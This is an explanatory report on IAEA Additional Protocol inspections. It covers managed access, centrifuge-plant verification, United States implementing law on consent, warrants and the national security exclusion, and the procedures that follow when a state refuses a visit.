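The state chooses whether to request managed access. In July 1996 Germany argued that managed access should be mandatory because the protocol extended safeguards into new areas, but the secretariat thought it inappropriate to impose it on states. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a fact sheet from the US government's NNSA, lists making arrangements for managed access at a state's request among the IAEA's obligations. A request does not reduce what the state has to declare. If a firm wants to cover a machine during a visit, the state must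 still report the workshop that houses it.

### Why "classified" and "national security" are not grounds

Safeguards agreements already contained a limited form of managed access. For example, a state can ask for a separate accounting area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without watching the step. The secretariat's first draft of the protocol relied on such provisions. Its second draft added an article on managed access because the IAEA would be seeking much more information. The article allowed managed access only for safety reasons and to protect proprietary or commercial secrets.

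In Committee 24, several states without nuclear weapons wanted more grounds for managed access. Belgium proposed adding physical protection. Germany wanted to cover proliferation-sensitive information, especially about centrifuges. It cited an agreement from the late 1950s under which the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany kept centrifuge technology classified, and called it one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever taken. Germany also proposed adding "classified" information, Mexico proposed "confidential or restricted" information, and Australia proposed national security.

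The Netherlands objected that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified, which would have let it create its own grounds for managed access. The United States said its arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union had shown that managed access could protect secrets and still give the necessary assurance. But it wanted to avoid a rule that made everything subject to managed access. It thought the existing grounds were enough, though physical protection and proliferation sensitivity might be added.

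Physical protection was easier to accept because delegations could give concrete examples. Germany mentioned site maps that nobody may take off the premises. Australia pointed out that guards in tense regions may use stricter measures than elsewhere, and that inspectors should not see those measures unless they need to know about them.

Germany offered to reconsider the word "classified" if the committee added security as a ground for managed access. By January 1997, Australia doubted its own phrase, "national security", because governments could interpret it differently. It proposed physical protection and proliferation-sensitive information instead. Germany agreed, and the chairman drafted the final list from these.

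Whether Article 7 protects a piece of information does not depend on whether a government has classified it. A drawing of a centrifuge rotor qualifies, classified or not, because it would help someone enrich uranium. Classification also does not always prevent disclosure. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, licensees must show IAEA representatives classified matter that is relevant to a visit, provided the Commission has authorised the representatives to see it.

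Ordinary military secrets do not fit well under the grounds for managed access. If the IAEA asked to take samples at a building on an air base, for example, the range of a radar there would not obviously be covered. The state could still switch off the radar screens before inspectors arrived, because the inspectors would not need to read them. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, kept a separate national security exclusion in its own protocol, but the model text offers other states no such exclusion.

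### Who decides what is secret and what is necessary

The state decides which items fall under a listed ground. If it considers a rotor's diameter commercially sensitive, the IAEA cannot overrule it. The IAEA decides which activities are necessary for its finding, and Rosenthal and colleagues note that this limit on managed access has no exceptions.

The agency's power to decide which activities are necessary is clearer in the negotiating record than in the protocol. The United States wanted the text to refer to activities that the IAEA "deems necessary", and Greece later proposed similar words. The chairman replied that the words were not needed because it was generally understood that the agency would determine what was necessary. The record shows no delegation disagreeing. A state in a dispute could point out that the words are missing, but negotiating records are an accepted way to resolve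 an ambiguity in a treaty.

Brazil proposed loosening the limits on managed access. States would still have had to let inspectors resolve an inconsistency or question, but they could have restricted the work needed to provide assurance that nothing was undeclared. A state could then have closed off part of a building on a nuclear site whenever the IAEA had no specific doubt about it. The committee kept the protection for both purposes and, at the suggestion of the United States, described the assurance as "credible".

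The two decisions can both stand because the same information may be both secret and necessary to the inspection. For example, the workshop that declared 20 centrifuge rotor tubes but bought enough steel for about 400 regards its machine settings, prices and customers' names as commercial secrets, and the state agrees. Inspectors need to know how many tubes the firm made and who received them, so it can cover the control panel and black out the prices, but not the customers' names. It might let the inspectors read those names in its office without copying them.

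Article 7 has no procedure for resolving a deadlock between the state and the IAEA. The IAEA decides what it needs, but its inspectors have no right to remove a machine's cover themselves. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says that the state must ultimately allow enough access to fulfil the purpose of the visit. The guidance has no legal force, but this is a fair reading of the article.

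### Routes, covers and limits on instruments

The protocol does not list techniques for managed access. The IAEA gives the example of a route through a building that avoids hazardous areas but still lets inspectors thoroughly understand what the building is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists several techniques, including removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment and logging off computers. It also allows a state to limit the analysis of samples to checking whether certain chemicals are present.

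An instrument can apply the same restriction automatically. Experts have proposed an "information barrier", a device that measures a sample and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether the result is acceptable. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 11 September 2012 from the Permanent Representatives* (2012), which reports on an expert meeting in Geneva, discusses its use in countries that do not want to reveal the exact composition of uranium they once made for weapons. The state has to be sure that the device does not store the full measurement, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green.

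Inspectors can also take samples where the state does not want them to look closely. A swipe from the outside of a machine may reveal how far someone has enriched uranium without showing how the machine works.

### Managed access at centrifuge plants

Centrifuge plants are the best-documented example, because the IAEA and the operators had to solve the problem there well before the protocol existed. The design of a centrifuge is both a commercial secret and a weapons risk. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, took designs from the European enrichment company Urenco to Pakistan, which used them in its weapon programme.

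Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands at first refused to let inspectors into the halls where the centrifuges run. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an oral history, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors who stayed outside could not rule out that the plant was diverting uranium or enriching it too far. Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project.

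The compromise works because inspectors can check how centrifuges are connected without seeing inside them. A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them into a cascade. Suppose a cascade raises natural uranium, at 0.71% uranium-235, to 4% for reactor fuel. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 rises from about 0.0072 to 0.0417, a factor of 5.8. If the operator fed that product into a second, identical cascade and the ratio rose by the same factor, the uranium would be about 20% enriched. A third cascade would bring it to almost 60% and a fourth to about 89%, which is usable in a weapon. Inspectors therefore most need to know whether anyone has joined the cascades together, which they can learn from the pipes.

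Ben Dekker, a Dutch safeguards adviser, described the visits at the Geneva meeting. They are typically unannounced, but the operator may delay entry by up to two hours. A limited number of inspectors follow a set route with an escort. They check how the main pipes run and how each cascade is connected. They also check that there are no links between cascades and no undeclared points for feeding in or drawing off uranium. They may take swipe samples but may not take notes or bring cameras or phones. The layout of a working hall is fixed and repetitive, so an extra pipe should stand out.

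Builders can make these checks easier. The IAEA's design guide for enrichment plants recommends pipework that inspectors can trace by eye. If a pipe has to run through a closed space, that stretch should be continuous, with no valves or means of drawing off gas. The operator can then keep the space closed without hiding anything that matters to the IAEA.

The protocol has been in force in Germany and the Netherlands since 2004. It gave inspectors access to centrifuge laboratories, factories that make centrifuge parts, and halls still under construction, where this approach is harder to apply.

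| | Working cascade hall | Research and manufacturing areas |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Pipe connections, and the absence of undeclared feed and withdrawal points | Type and scale of work, and the absence of undeclared enrichment |
| What they compare it with | Design information sealed at the plant | Declarations about the site, ten-year plans and exports |
| Secrets in view | Normally no centrifuge components | Components and varied equipment, which may change often |
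| Main protection | Set routes, escorts, no notes or cameras | Viewing from a distance, covers, short stays, escorts, no notes or photographs |

In a factory, the secret parts may be what inspectors have come to assess. If inspectors can see from the doorway that a room holds finished tubes, they do not need to walk among them. Staff can cover details in advance, although Dekker warned that this may delay entry. Inspectors cannot confirm the scale of the work by counting items alone, so they have to combine what they see with other information. Dekker also considered experience and intuition important.

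Because notes and photographs are banned, inspectors have to describe unfamiliar equipment to their colleagues from memory. The ban is less of a problem in a cascade hall, where they know in advance what to look for.

Monitoring instruments could also reveal sensitive information. Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* summarises a meeting of 77 operators, inspectors, officials and researchers from 13 countries. The participants agreed that centrifuge technology had to remain a state secret and that the physical presence of inspectors was invaluable. They were divided over detailed monitoring of the gas flowing into and out of cascades, which would detect misuse more thoroughly than checks on material entering and leaving the plant, but would produce data that could reveal centrifuge technology.

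### Agreeing the arrangements in time

The negotiators left no procedure for agreeing on managed access measures within the protocol's notice periods. On a nuclear site, a state may have only two hours to decide what to cover, find covers and agree on a route with the inspectors. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record on how to do this, or on whether a state must ask for managed access before the IAEA requests a visit.

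Neither Article 4 nor Article 7 suspends the notice period while the state and the IAEA negotiate managed access arrangements. The natural reading is that the arrangements have to be ready when the period ends. Otherwise, a state given two hours' notice could delay access for two weeks by disputing where to place a screen.

Article 7.b lets a state tell the IAEA, when it submits its declaration, where managed access may apply. During drafting, South Africa thought it impractical to require this because a state could hardly keep the information up to date for every location. Belgium, Germany and South Korea wanted to delete the clause. The United States and seven other states defended it, and the secretariat reported that participants in field trials had used the procedure easily and avoided surprises. A state would have to say only where it might need managed access, not what the arrangements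 would be. The final text makes this notice optional.

An honest state has good reason to tell the IAEA in advance which locations contain sensitive items. Its request to cover secret equipment in a laboratory is more believable if it reported the equipment a year earlier than if it first mentioned it an hour after the IAEA gave notice of a visit. With advance information, the IAEA can also send inspectors who know what they would need to see there.

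The state and the IAEA can settle the details of managed access in a subsidiary arrangement. For a particular building, it could specify the route, the objects staff may cover, the equipment inspectors may carry, and who can resolve a disagreement on the spot. Article 7.c lets a state use managed access before the arrangement enters into force, so visits do not have to wait for it.

Participants in the Geneva meeting disagreed about how much to write down in advance. Some thought it impossible to foresee every situation and preferred a few principles, while others answered that much is known beforehand. Detailed rules suit a cascade hall that hardly changes, but they cannot cover a warehouse that the state never declared and the IAEA had not named before requesting access. For such places, a state needs trained escorts, a supply of covers and an official authorized to make decisions.

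Practice also helps protect sensitive information. According to UKNI (2012), Britain and Norway have rehearsed managed access to highly sensitive facilities since 2007, although their exercises concern verifying nuclear disarmament.

### What happens to the information inspectors obtain

Even a well-managed visit reveals something, and the state's declaration may contain commercial secrets. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime covers what the agency learns under both the safeguards agreement and the protocol.

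The IAEA's safeguards rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, already barred its staff from disclosing commercial or industrial secrets. In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no breach of the similar duty in comprehensive safeguards agreements. But states would hand over much more information under the Additional Protocol, and Japan complained that the draft article contained no mechanism for protecting it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has an annex on confidentiality.

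Several governments wanted to settle in advance what would happen after a leak. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to monitor the rules. Spain wanted the text to spell out the agency's responsibility. Brazil argued for giving the agency less information because it would be hard to prosecute an inspector who had left the IAEA.

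The committee adopted none of these proposals. The secretariat had argued that practical measures should stay outside the protocol because they would need constant updating. Article 15 therefore requires the confidentiality regime to include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

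The secretariat submitted its description of the regime in February 1997. The Board generally endorsed it in March but asked for a supplement that took account of members' suggestions. When the Board approved the model protocol in May, it told the director general to keep the regime up to date and report on it periodically. Further papers followed in 1997, 1998 and 1999, and a progress report in February 2002.

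Board review puts pressure on the secretariat to maintain good rules, but it cannot undo a leak. The IAEA can dismiss an employee who leaks information, but criminal prosecution depends on national law. Germany's proposal would have dealt with this better, though it would have required every member state to adopt suitable legislation.

Some participants at Urenco's conference were worried because IAEA staff, unlike employees of Euratom and the enrichment companies, do not have security clearance from the host countries. Many also thought it unwise to send monitoring data automatically to Vienna, where people unknown to the host state might see it.

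These worries are a good reason to limit what leaves the site. Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA must be prepared to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises. The IAEA's design guide suggests storing such documents at the plant under the seals of both the agency and the state. Inspectors can then consult them again, and either side can see whether someone has opened the store since the last visit.

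### Whether a state could use managed access to hide a violation

A state could cover an undeclared centrifuge and call it a trade secret. Because the state decides what is commercially sensitive, the IAEA could not overturn that claim, but it could insist on establishing what the object was. Inspectors might ask to see its outline or the pipes leading to it, take a swipe sample from the floor around it, or measure radiation through the cover. If none of this settled the matter and the state allowed nothing more, the IAEA could withhold its finding.

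If nobody has explained the purpose of a covered object, the IAEA cannot conclude from seeing it that nothing is undeclared. This protects other countries from false reassurance. The inspectors also learn the object's location and size, which they would not have learned from outside the building.

Withholding a finding puts less pressure on the state itself. In 2007, 82 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded for 47 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It was still evaluating whether the other 35 had anything undeclared. A state that kept its machine covered could remain under evaluation for a long time without attracting much attention.

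A more serious danger is that an arrangement satisfies the inspectors when it shouldn't. If they agree to a route that misses the one pipe joining two cascades, they may report in good faith that they found nothing. This is less likely in a hall with a repetitive layout than in a laboratory where the equipment changes between visits. The best protection is to let inspectors change the route when they see something unexpected, even if staff need a few minutes to cover something sensitive.

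Without managed access, the IAEA often gets no access at all, as it found at Almelo. By 2012 the inspection schedule for Urenco's plants included ten unannounced visits a year to cascade halls. The agency learns far more from those visits than it could from outside, even though the rotors stay hidden. The visits are weaker evidence of how managed access would work in a hostile country, because the Dutch and German governments wanted the inspections to succeed.

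Managed access is useful to a state that wants to obstruct mainly as a way to delay, since the state can offer to uncover a different part of an item at each meeting. The IAEA can make this harder by telling the state in writing which covered item leaves the question unresolved and what evidence would resolve it. If the state still offers nothing useful, the agency can treat this as a denial of access and take it to the Board.

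## How a government carries out a visit: the United States rules

The Additional Protocol binds the state but not private companies, so a government needs authority under its own law to let IAEA inspectors into a private factory. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes domestic law. Hirsch explains that the American protocol does not, so Congress had to pass an act before officials could collect declarations from private firms or take inspectors onto their premises.

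The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution also limits what such an act can do, because it protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In January 2004, at the Justice Department's request, the American ambassador in Vienna told the IAEA that visits would have to be consistent with the amendment. According to testimony printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the United States would ratify the protocol only after the IAEA accepted this condition. American law thus subjects visits to the constitutional limits that Committee 24 had kept out of the access article.

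Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and the protocol entered into force in January 2009. The U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* prohibits any visit in the country without the government's authorisation.

The agency in charge of a visit depends on the location. According to *Additional Protocol*, a page of answers for industry from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the NRC handles visits to the companies it licenses, such as reactor operators, and other agencies handle visits to their own locations. Most other companies deal with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose procedure is in Part 784 of the department's regulations, *Complementary Access* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008).

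### Written notice and four hours to decide

The IAEA needs a question or inconsistency to visit, for example, an Ohio firm that makes centrifuge rotor tubes and holds no nuclear licence. The firm will therefore normally hear about the problem before any inspector comes, because BIS passes on the IAEA's question in writing. The firm usually has 15 calendar days to supply the information that would settle it.

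If the answer leaves the matter open, the IAEA gives the US government at least 24 hours' notice of a visit. BIS then sends the firm its own written notice as soon as possible, by fax. The notice must give:

- the purpose of the visit
- the basis for selecting the location
- the activities the inspectors will carry out
- the expected start and length of the visit
- the inspectors' names and titles

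If BIS cannot reach anyone in charge, it may post the notice prominently at the premises. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* requires a separate notice for each visit, including return visits.

The firm has four hours to say whether it consents. The decision belongs to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge, and the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* allows that person to refuse "for any reason or no reason". Consent covers every area, object and record that the inspectors need for the purpose of the visit, except national security information and certain military technology under export control. The firm must point out any such technology to the officials, because inspectors may see it only with separate government authorisation.

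If the firm refuses or lets the four hours pass, BIS seeks a warrant. This should rarely happen. By 2004, inspectors had inspected American companies hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Hirsch found that only one operator had refused consent. This is good evidence that ordinary firms will cooperate, but weaker evidence about firms that have broken the reporting rules, which are the most likely to insist on a warrant.

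### What the government must show a judge

The government needs an administrative search warrant, the kind American courts issue for regulatory inspections. A 2008 executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, authorises the Secretary of Commerce to obtain and execute one, with the Attorney General's help if necessary. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks for a different procedure.

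Officials must submit a sworn statement that the protocol is in force, that it covers the location, and that the purpose of the visit and the request comply with Article 4. They must also assure the judge that the inspectors will do and collect only what Article 6 allows. The statement lists the items, documents and areas the search will cover and gives the search's expected dates, length and times of day.

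The hardest part is justifying the choice of location. The government can show probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that information reported about a location is incorrect or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this. Otherwise, it must show that it chose the location under a reasonable general plan with specific neutral criteria. A rule for choosing among all declared uranium mines might qualify.

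A judge who receives a proper statement must issue the warrant "promptly". Hirsch, writing about an earlier bill with the same instruction, doubted that it would bind a judge. He read it as expressing hope that the United States could meet the protocol's 24-hour limit.

The schedule is tight. If the IAEA gives notice at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fax reaches a firm in Ohio at 11, the firm has until 3 p.m. to answer. If it refuses at the last minute, officials have 18 hours to get a warrant from a judge before the inspectors are due, and most of those hours fall outside the working day. Officials can save time by preparing the warrant papers while the IAEA and the government are still discussing the original question.

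A more serious difficulty is that probable cause may be a higher standard than the protocol's own. To request access, the IAEA needs a question or an inconsistency, which can arise without specific evidence of a violation. Records showing that the firm bought twenty times the steel it needed would probably meet both standards. A puzzling gap in its declaration might justify a request under Article 4 but fail to persuade a judge. Relying on a neutral plan instead would be of little use here, because the IAEA would have picked the firm for a reason specific to it.

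If a judge refused a warrant for the Ohio factory, the United States could still meet its obligation by making every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. It has no such alternative for a uranium mine. The IAEA may select a mine even if it has no doubts about it. The government would then have no evidence of a false report to offer the judge, and would need to show that the mine was chosen by neutral criteria. If it could not, it would have to break either its promise to the IAEA or its own law.

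Congress made an exception for visits at two hours' notice or less, because the notice is shorter than the four-hour consent period. For these visits, which take place only on nuclear sites, officials may enter without consent or a warrant where the Fourth Amendment allows it. The earlier bill would have let them do so at any location where the Constitution required neither. The final act therefore protects owners more than the Constitution requires.

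Anyone who wilfully blocks, disrupts or delays an authorised visit breaks the law. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. The act gives owners the right to withhold consent, so the penalty matters mainly once the government has a warrant.

### The officials who come with the inspectors

When the Ohio firm answers the notice, it can also ask BIS for an advance team to help it prepare, free of charge. The team can arrange practical matters and look for export-controlled technology before the inspectors arrive. An inexperienced firm would need a team most when the IAEA has given only 24 hours' notice, but BIS warns that one may not be available then.

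A host team of American officials must accompany the inspectors throughout the visit. The team and the inspectors must show identification before they enter. Another section of the U.S. Code bars nationals of any country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism from inspecting in the United States.

BIS may invite other agencies to join the host team, but the team may not include employees of the Environmental Protection Agency or of the federal agencies for workplace and mine safety. If they could attend, an owner might refuse entry for fear of a fine over a blocked fire exit or a leaking drum. Excluding them does little to hinder the IAEA's work.

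Before the visit begins, the firm briefs both teams on the safety and security rules they must follow. It may also describe the plant, introduce key staff, update its earlier reports and propose a plan for the visit. The briefing may last no more than an hour, which prevents a reluctant manager from using it to delay the visit.

The host team tries to keep the visit within business hours, but the regulations allow it to start or continue outside them. This is more permissive than the protocol, which lets a state insist on regular working hours.

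The leader of the host team consults the firm and then agrees which areas the inspectors may observe. The leader also decides whether each request to enter a room, examine an object or carry out an activity is consistent with the protocol. If an inspector asks to look inside a locked storeroom, the firm's manager can object, but the government decides.

### Which records are out of bounds

The firm must be ready to show the inspectors the documents it used to prepare its reports under the protocol. If it has changed hands, the previous owner must provide any older records that the new one lacks. Seven kinds of record are normally closed to the inspectors:

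- financial data, except production data
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- pricing data
- personnel data
- patent data
- data kept to comply with environmental or workplace health and safety rules
- research data, unless the firm reported them on its protocol forms

These limits fit the protocol fairly well, because Article 6 gives inspectors access only to production and shipping records at a factory without nuclear material. Inspectors could see how many tubes the Ohio firm shipped, and where, without learning what the customers paid.

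Closed records can still contain information useful to inspectors. For example, a file of workers' radiation doses, kept for safety regulators, might show whether anyone had handled uranium in a workshop that declared none. The host team leader can therefore open any of the seven categories after hearing from the firm and consulting the rest of the team, but only if the leader finds that access is appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit.

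Committee 24 understood that the IAEA would decide which activities were necessary, but the regulations give this decision to an American official. The act is more careful and closes the seven categories "unless required by the Additional Protocol". If the IAEA could show that it needed the radiation file for its finding and that Article 6 covered the file, the leader would have no sound basis in the act for keeping it closed.

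### Consent before anything leaves

Inspectors can call IAEA headquarters in Vienna during a visit, and the regulations provide for protecting their communications. However, inspectors may not remove or transmit any document, photograph, recording or sample from the location without the host team's consent.

The model protocol contains no such condition, though Article 14 requires the IAEA to take account of commercial secrets. If a customer's drawing appeared in the background of a photograph, the host team could reasonably ask the inspector to retake it from another angle. But withholding the only picture of an unexplained machine would obstruct the visit, and the regulations contain no test for distinguishing the two cases.

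### The national security exclusion

All the steps so far could apply, with small changes, in a country without nuclear weapons. Article 1.b of the United States protocol adds a right that no such country has. It lets the United States exclude any case where applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them.

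The United States alone decides when to use this exclusion and does not have to explain its decision to the IAEA. Officials can apply it by leaving a place out of the declaration or by denying inspectors access during a visit. A defence official told the Senate committee that any agency with a national security interest at stake could invoke it, even if another agency was leading the visit. Under Article 1.c, the government can instead admit inspectors and use managed access to protect national security.

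In April 2002 Ambassador Kenneth Brill wrote to the IAEA that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions, and that they might cover some activities within the civil nuclear programme. The government would declare only unclassified activities to which it could give enough access for the IAEA to check the declaration. The IAEA did not reply, and Senate staff who asked its officials about the letter found no sign of a negative reaction.

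Congress later made part of the exclusion mandatory. Under the U.S. Code, if a current or former Defense or Energy Department location has direct national security significance, the government may not declare it or open it to inspection under the protocol. At least once every five years, the president must also assess the vulnerability of every location open to the IAEA.

Because the United States can use the exclusion without giving reasons, it could exempt so much that the agreement would have little effect. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, assured senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption". Hirsch argues that officials must not read it so broadly that the basic duty to apply the protocol becomes meaningless. Nothing in the protocol enforces that limit, so the IAEA depends on the United States to use the exclusion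 sparingly.

### No environmental samples until the President reports

The strictest American rule covers location-specific environmental sampling, the IAEA's best tool for finding undeclared nuclear work. The United States may not permit this sampling anywhere on its territory until the president has made a determination about the proposed use and reported it to Congress. BIS will not seek access for sampling before then.

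The president must determine that the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a state without nuclear weapons, and that it will not give the agency access to anything of direct national security significance. The president must also determine that the United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA, or has itself invited the sampling under Article 8.

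For the first condition, Congress barred the president from calling sampling necessary because it would set a good example or build political support for sampling elsewhere. A trial of a new technique at an American plant might meet the condition if the IAEA could not test it properly anywhere else.

The rule addresses a real risk, since a swipe from a building near a weapons plant could carry particles that reveal what the plant makes. In the Brill letter, the United States had already announced that it would refuse sampling at every current or former weapons production site. But the act relies on the national security exclusion to restrict sampling everywhere, including at a private workshop that has never done defence work. The exclusion covers only access with direct national security significance, so it does not seem to justify refusing sampling at such a workshop.

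The restriction affects undeclared places most, because inspectors there have to begin with environmental samples, which they cannot take without the president's report. The IAEA's right to choose a place for itself therefore has very little practical value in the United States, unless the government offers more than the protocol requires.

### How far the rules depart from the model

| Subject | Model protocol | United States | Source of the difference |
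|---|---|---|---|
| National security | No exclusion | The government may exclude access without explanation | US protocol, Article 1.b |
| Grounds for managed access | Proliferation-sensitive information, safety and physical protection, commercial secrets | Also direct national security significance | US protocol, Article 1.c |
| Limit on managed access | It may not prevent activities the IAEA needs for its finding | If it does, the host team makes every reasonable effort to find an alternative | Regulations |
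| Environmental sampling | Listed for every kind of place | None until the president reports to Congress | Act of Congress |
| Removing samples and photographs | No consent rule | The host team must consent | Regulations |

The IAEA agreed to the first two differences when it signed the American protocol in 1998. The other three come from domestic law, which cannot reduce the United States' obligations to the IAEA under the treaty. These three might not matter in most visits, but if they prevented a visit that the protocol required and no exclusion applied, the United States would be in breach.

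Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation in the negotiations, also saw a risk that other states would copy American practice. States without nuclear weapons have no national security exclusion, but they do have the same clauses on managed access, communications and permitted activities. Wulf advised American officials to ask, for each step they took under those clauses, whether a country like Iran should have a similar right. The rule on photographs does badly on that test, because it would let a government hiding a laboratory approve every picture before it left the building.

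### Why other governments accepted the exclusion

The United States did not have to accept complementary access, because the NPT requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA would learn nothing new from a visit to look for secret American activities, since the country is already known to have weapons and undeclared nuclear work. The agency had carried out only 18 inspections there between 1980 and 2004, although more than 250 facilities were eligible, and since 1993 it had inspected only at the government's request.

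Wulf recalled that Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain led the opposition to a strong protocol. They argued that their nuclear industries would be at a competitive disadvantage if American firms were spared the paperwork and visits, and that their parliaments would not accept a burden that the United States had avoided. President Lyndon Johnson had set a precedent in 1967, when he answered the same complaint by offering to put American civil facilities under safeguards.

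President Bill Clinton made a similar offer during the protocol negotiations, and Wulf believed there might have been no protocol without it. The German and Japanese governments later cited the offer when they asked their legislatures to approve their own protocols.

The exclusion was acceptable because it preserved the commercial bargain, which was that American companies would face the same obligations as foreign ones. An American manufacturer of centrifuge parts, like a German one, has to report its work and may receive inspectors, and it has no stronger right to protect its trade secrets. The bargain was partly symbolic, since the IAEA had little reason to visit the American firm.

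### Firmer entry in Japan and Canada

Japan and Canada, two of the countries that had resisted a strong protocol, wrote laws that make it harder for an owner to refuse a visit. Japan's act on nuclear materials and reactors lets people designated by the IAEA, accompanied by Japanese officials, enter premises within the limits of the protocol without a warrant or the owner's consent. Anyone who refuses or obstructs them commits an offence.

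Canada relies heavily on licensing. Its general nuclear safety regulations require every licensee to take all necessary measures to help the country comply with its safeguards agreements. A uranium processor that turned inspectors away would break these regulations and could put its licence at risk. The regulator therefore has strong leverage over the nuclear industry, but less over a machine shop that needs no nuclear licence.

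The Japanese approach suits short notice best, because officials do not spend part of the 24 hours waiting for an owner's answer or looking for a judge. It also gives the owner less protection, since no court reviews the reason for the visit before the inspectors enter. Under the American procedure a court does review it, but a firm that wants to delay can stay silent for four hours and leave the government to find a judge overnight.

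## Reports after a visit, and what happens when a state refuses

Article 10 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to tell the state, within set deadlines, what it did during a complementary access visit and, if it had raised a question or inconsistency, what it found. The protocol has no article on refusal, so if a state keeps inspectors out, the IAEA relies on the safeguards agreement. Under that agreement, the Board of Governors can demand access and report the state to the UN Security Council.

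| Report to the state | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 60 days after the IAEA carries them out | All work under the protocol, including analysis of information |
| Results | As soon as possible, and within 30 days of the IAEA establishing them | Only questions or inconsistencies that the IAEA has raised with the state |
| Conclusions | Every year | The IAEA's work under the protocol as a whole |

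If inspectors took samples at the undeclared warehouse on 2 March and the IAEA had its results on 20 April, the report on activities would be due by 1 May and the report on results by 20 May. The protocol does not limit how long the IAEA may take to establish a result, so the second deadline does not guarantee a prompt report.

If a visit to a nuclear site did not concern a particular question, the state is not entitled to a report on the results. The secretariat told Committee 24 that its existing practice for inspections was to give states detailed results only when there was a discrepancy or some other problem.

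The secretariat's first three drafts had no article on reports, because paragraph 90 of the model safeguards agreement already required the IAEA to inform states about inspections. In June 1996 South Africa asked how states would learn the results of complementary access, and Japan and the United States then proposed similar articles. Argentina also wanted the IAEA to give states the analysis behind its conclusions, but the final text does not require this. States could have used the analysis to check the agency's reasoning, but a state with a hidden plant could also have learned which evidence had revealed it.

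### What one visit can establish

If inspectors find nothing wrong, the IAEA can say only that they detected nothing undeclared in the rooms they entered that day. Clean swipe samples also provide some evidence about past activity, but not about what might be installed later.

A few visits achieve little without other information. If a country has 200 buildings on its nuclear sites and one hides a laboratory, inspectors who visit ten at random each year have a 5% chance of entering that building in any given year. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if the laboratory never moves. If satellite images and trade records narrow the search to 20 buildings, ten visits give a 50% chance in the first year.

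The IAEA therefore combines visits with everything else it knows before it draws a yearly conclusion about the whole state. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it can conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities only after it has:

- evaluated all the information available to it about the state's nuclear activities
- carried out complementary access as necessary
- addressed every anomaly, question and inconsistency it has identified

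To draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, the IAEA must also have found no sign of a possible proliferation concern. If it can't draw that conclusion, it normally concludes only that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

The IAEA does not have to make a fixed number of visits before drawing the broader conclusion for a state, but an unresolved question about a single warehouse can delay it. Refusing a visit can therefore delay the conclusion even if the Board takes no action.

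In 2026 the EEAS reported that 75 states had the broader conclusion, the same number the IAEA reported for 2024. Another 63 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force but were still under evaluation. Of all states with both in force, 54% had the broader conclusion, slightly below the 57% of 2007, although far more states now have protocols.

### The paragraphs that apply to a refusal

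Article 1 of the protocol extends the dispute provisions of the safeguards agreement to complementary access. The model text of that agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), has seven relevant paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 9 | The director general can refer a state to the Board if it impedes inspections by repeatedly rejecting inspectors |
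| 18 | The Board can call on a state to take "essential and urgent" action without delay |
| 19 | The Board can report to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material |
| 20 | Either side can require consultations |
| 21 | The state can ask the Board to consider a question about the agreement, and can take part in the discussion |
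| 22 | Either side can take an unsettled dispute to binding arbitration, except a dispute over a finding under paragraph 19 |
| 77 | The same procedures apply to disagreements over extra access for special inspections |

A dispute would normally begin with consultations under paragraph 20. The state might offer a substitute for access or challenge the request.

Iran refused in 2020, when the IAEA (2020) asked for access to two undeclared locations. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note On the Report of the IAEA Director General* objected that the agency had not given the credible reasons Article 4.c required. Iran also denied that it had to answer allegations about past activities, as Murphy and Irish (2020) reported in *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Admonishes Iran for Denying Access to Two Sites*. It let the inspectors in later that year.

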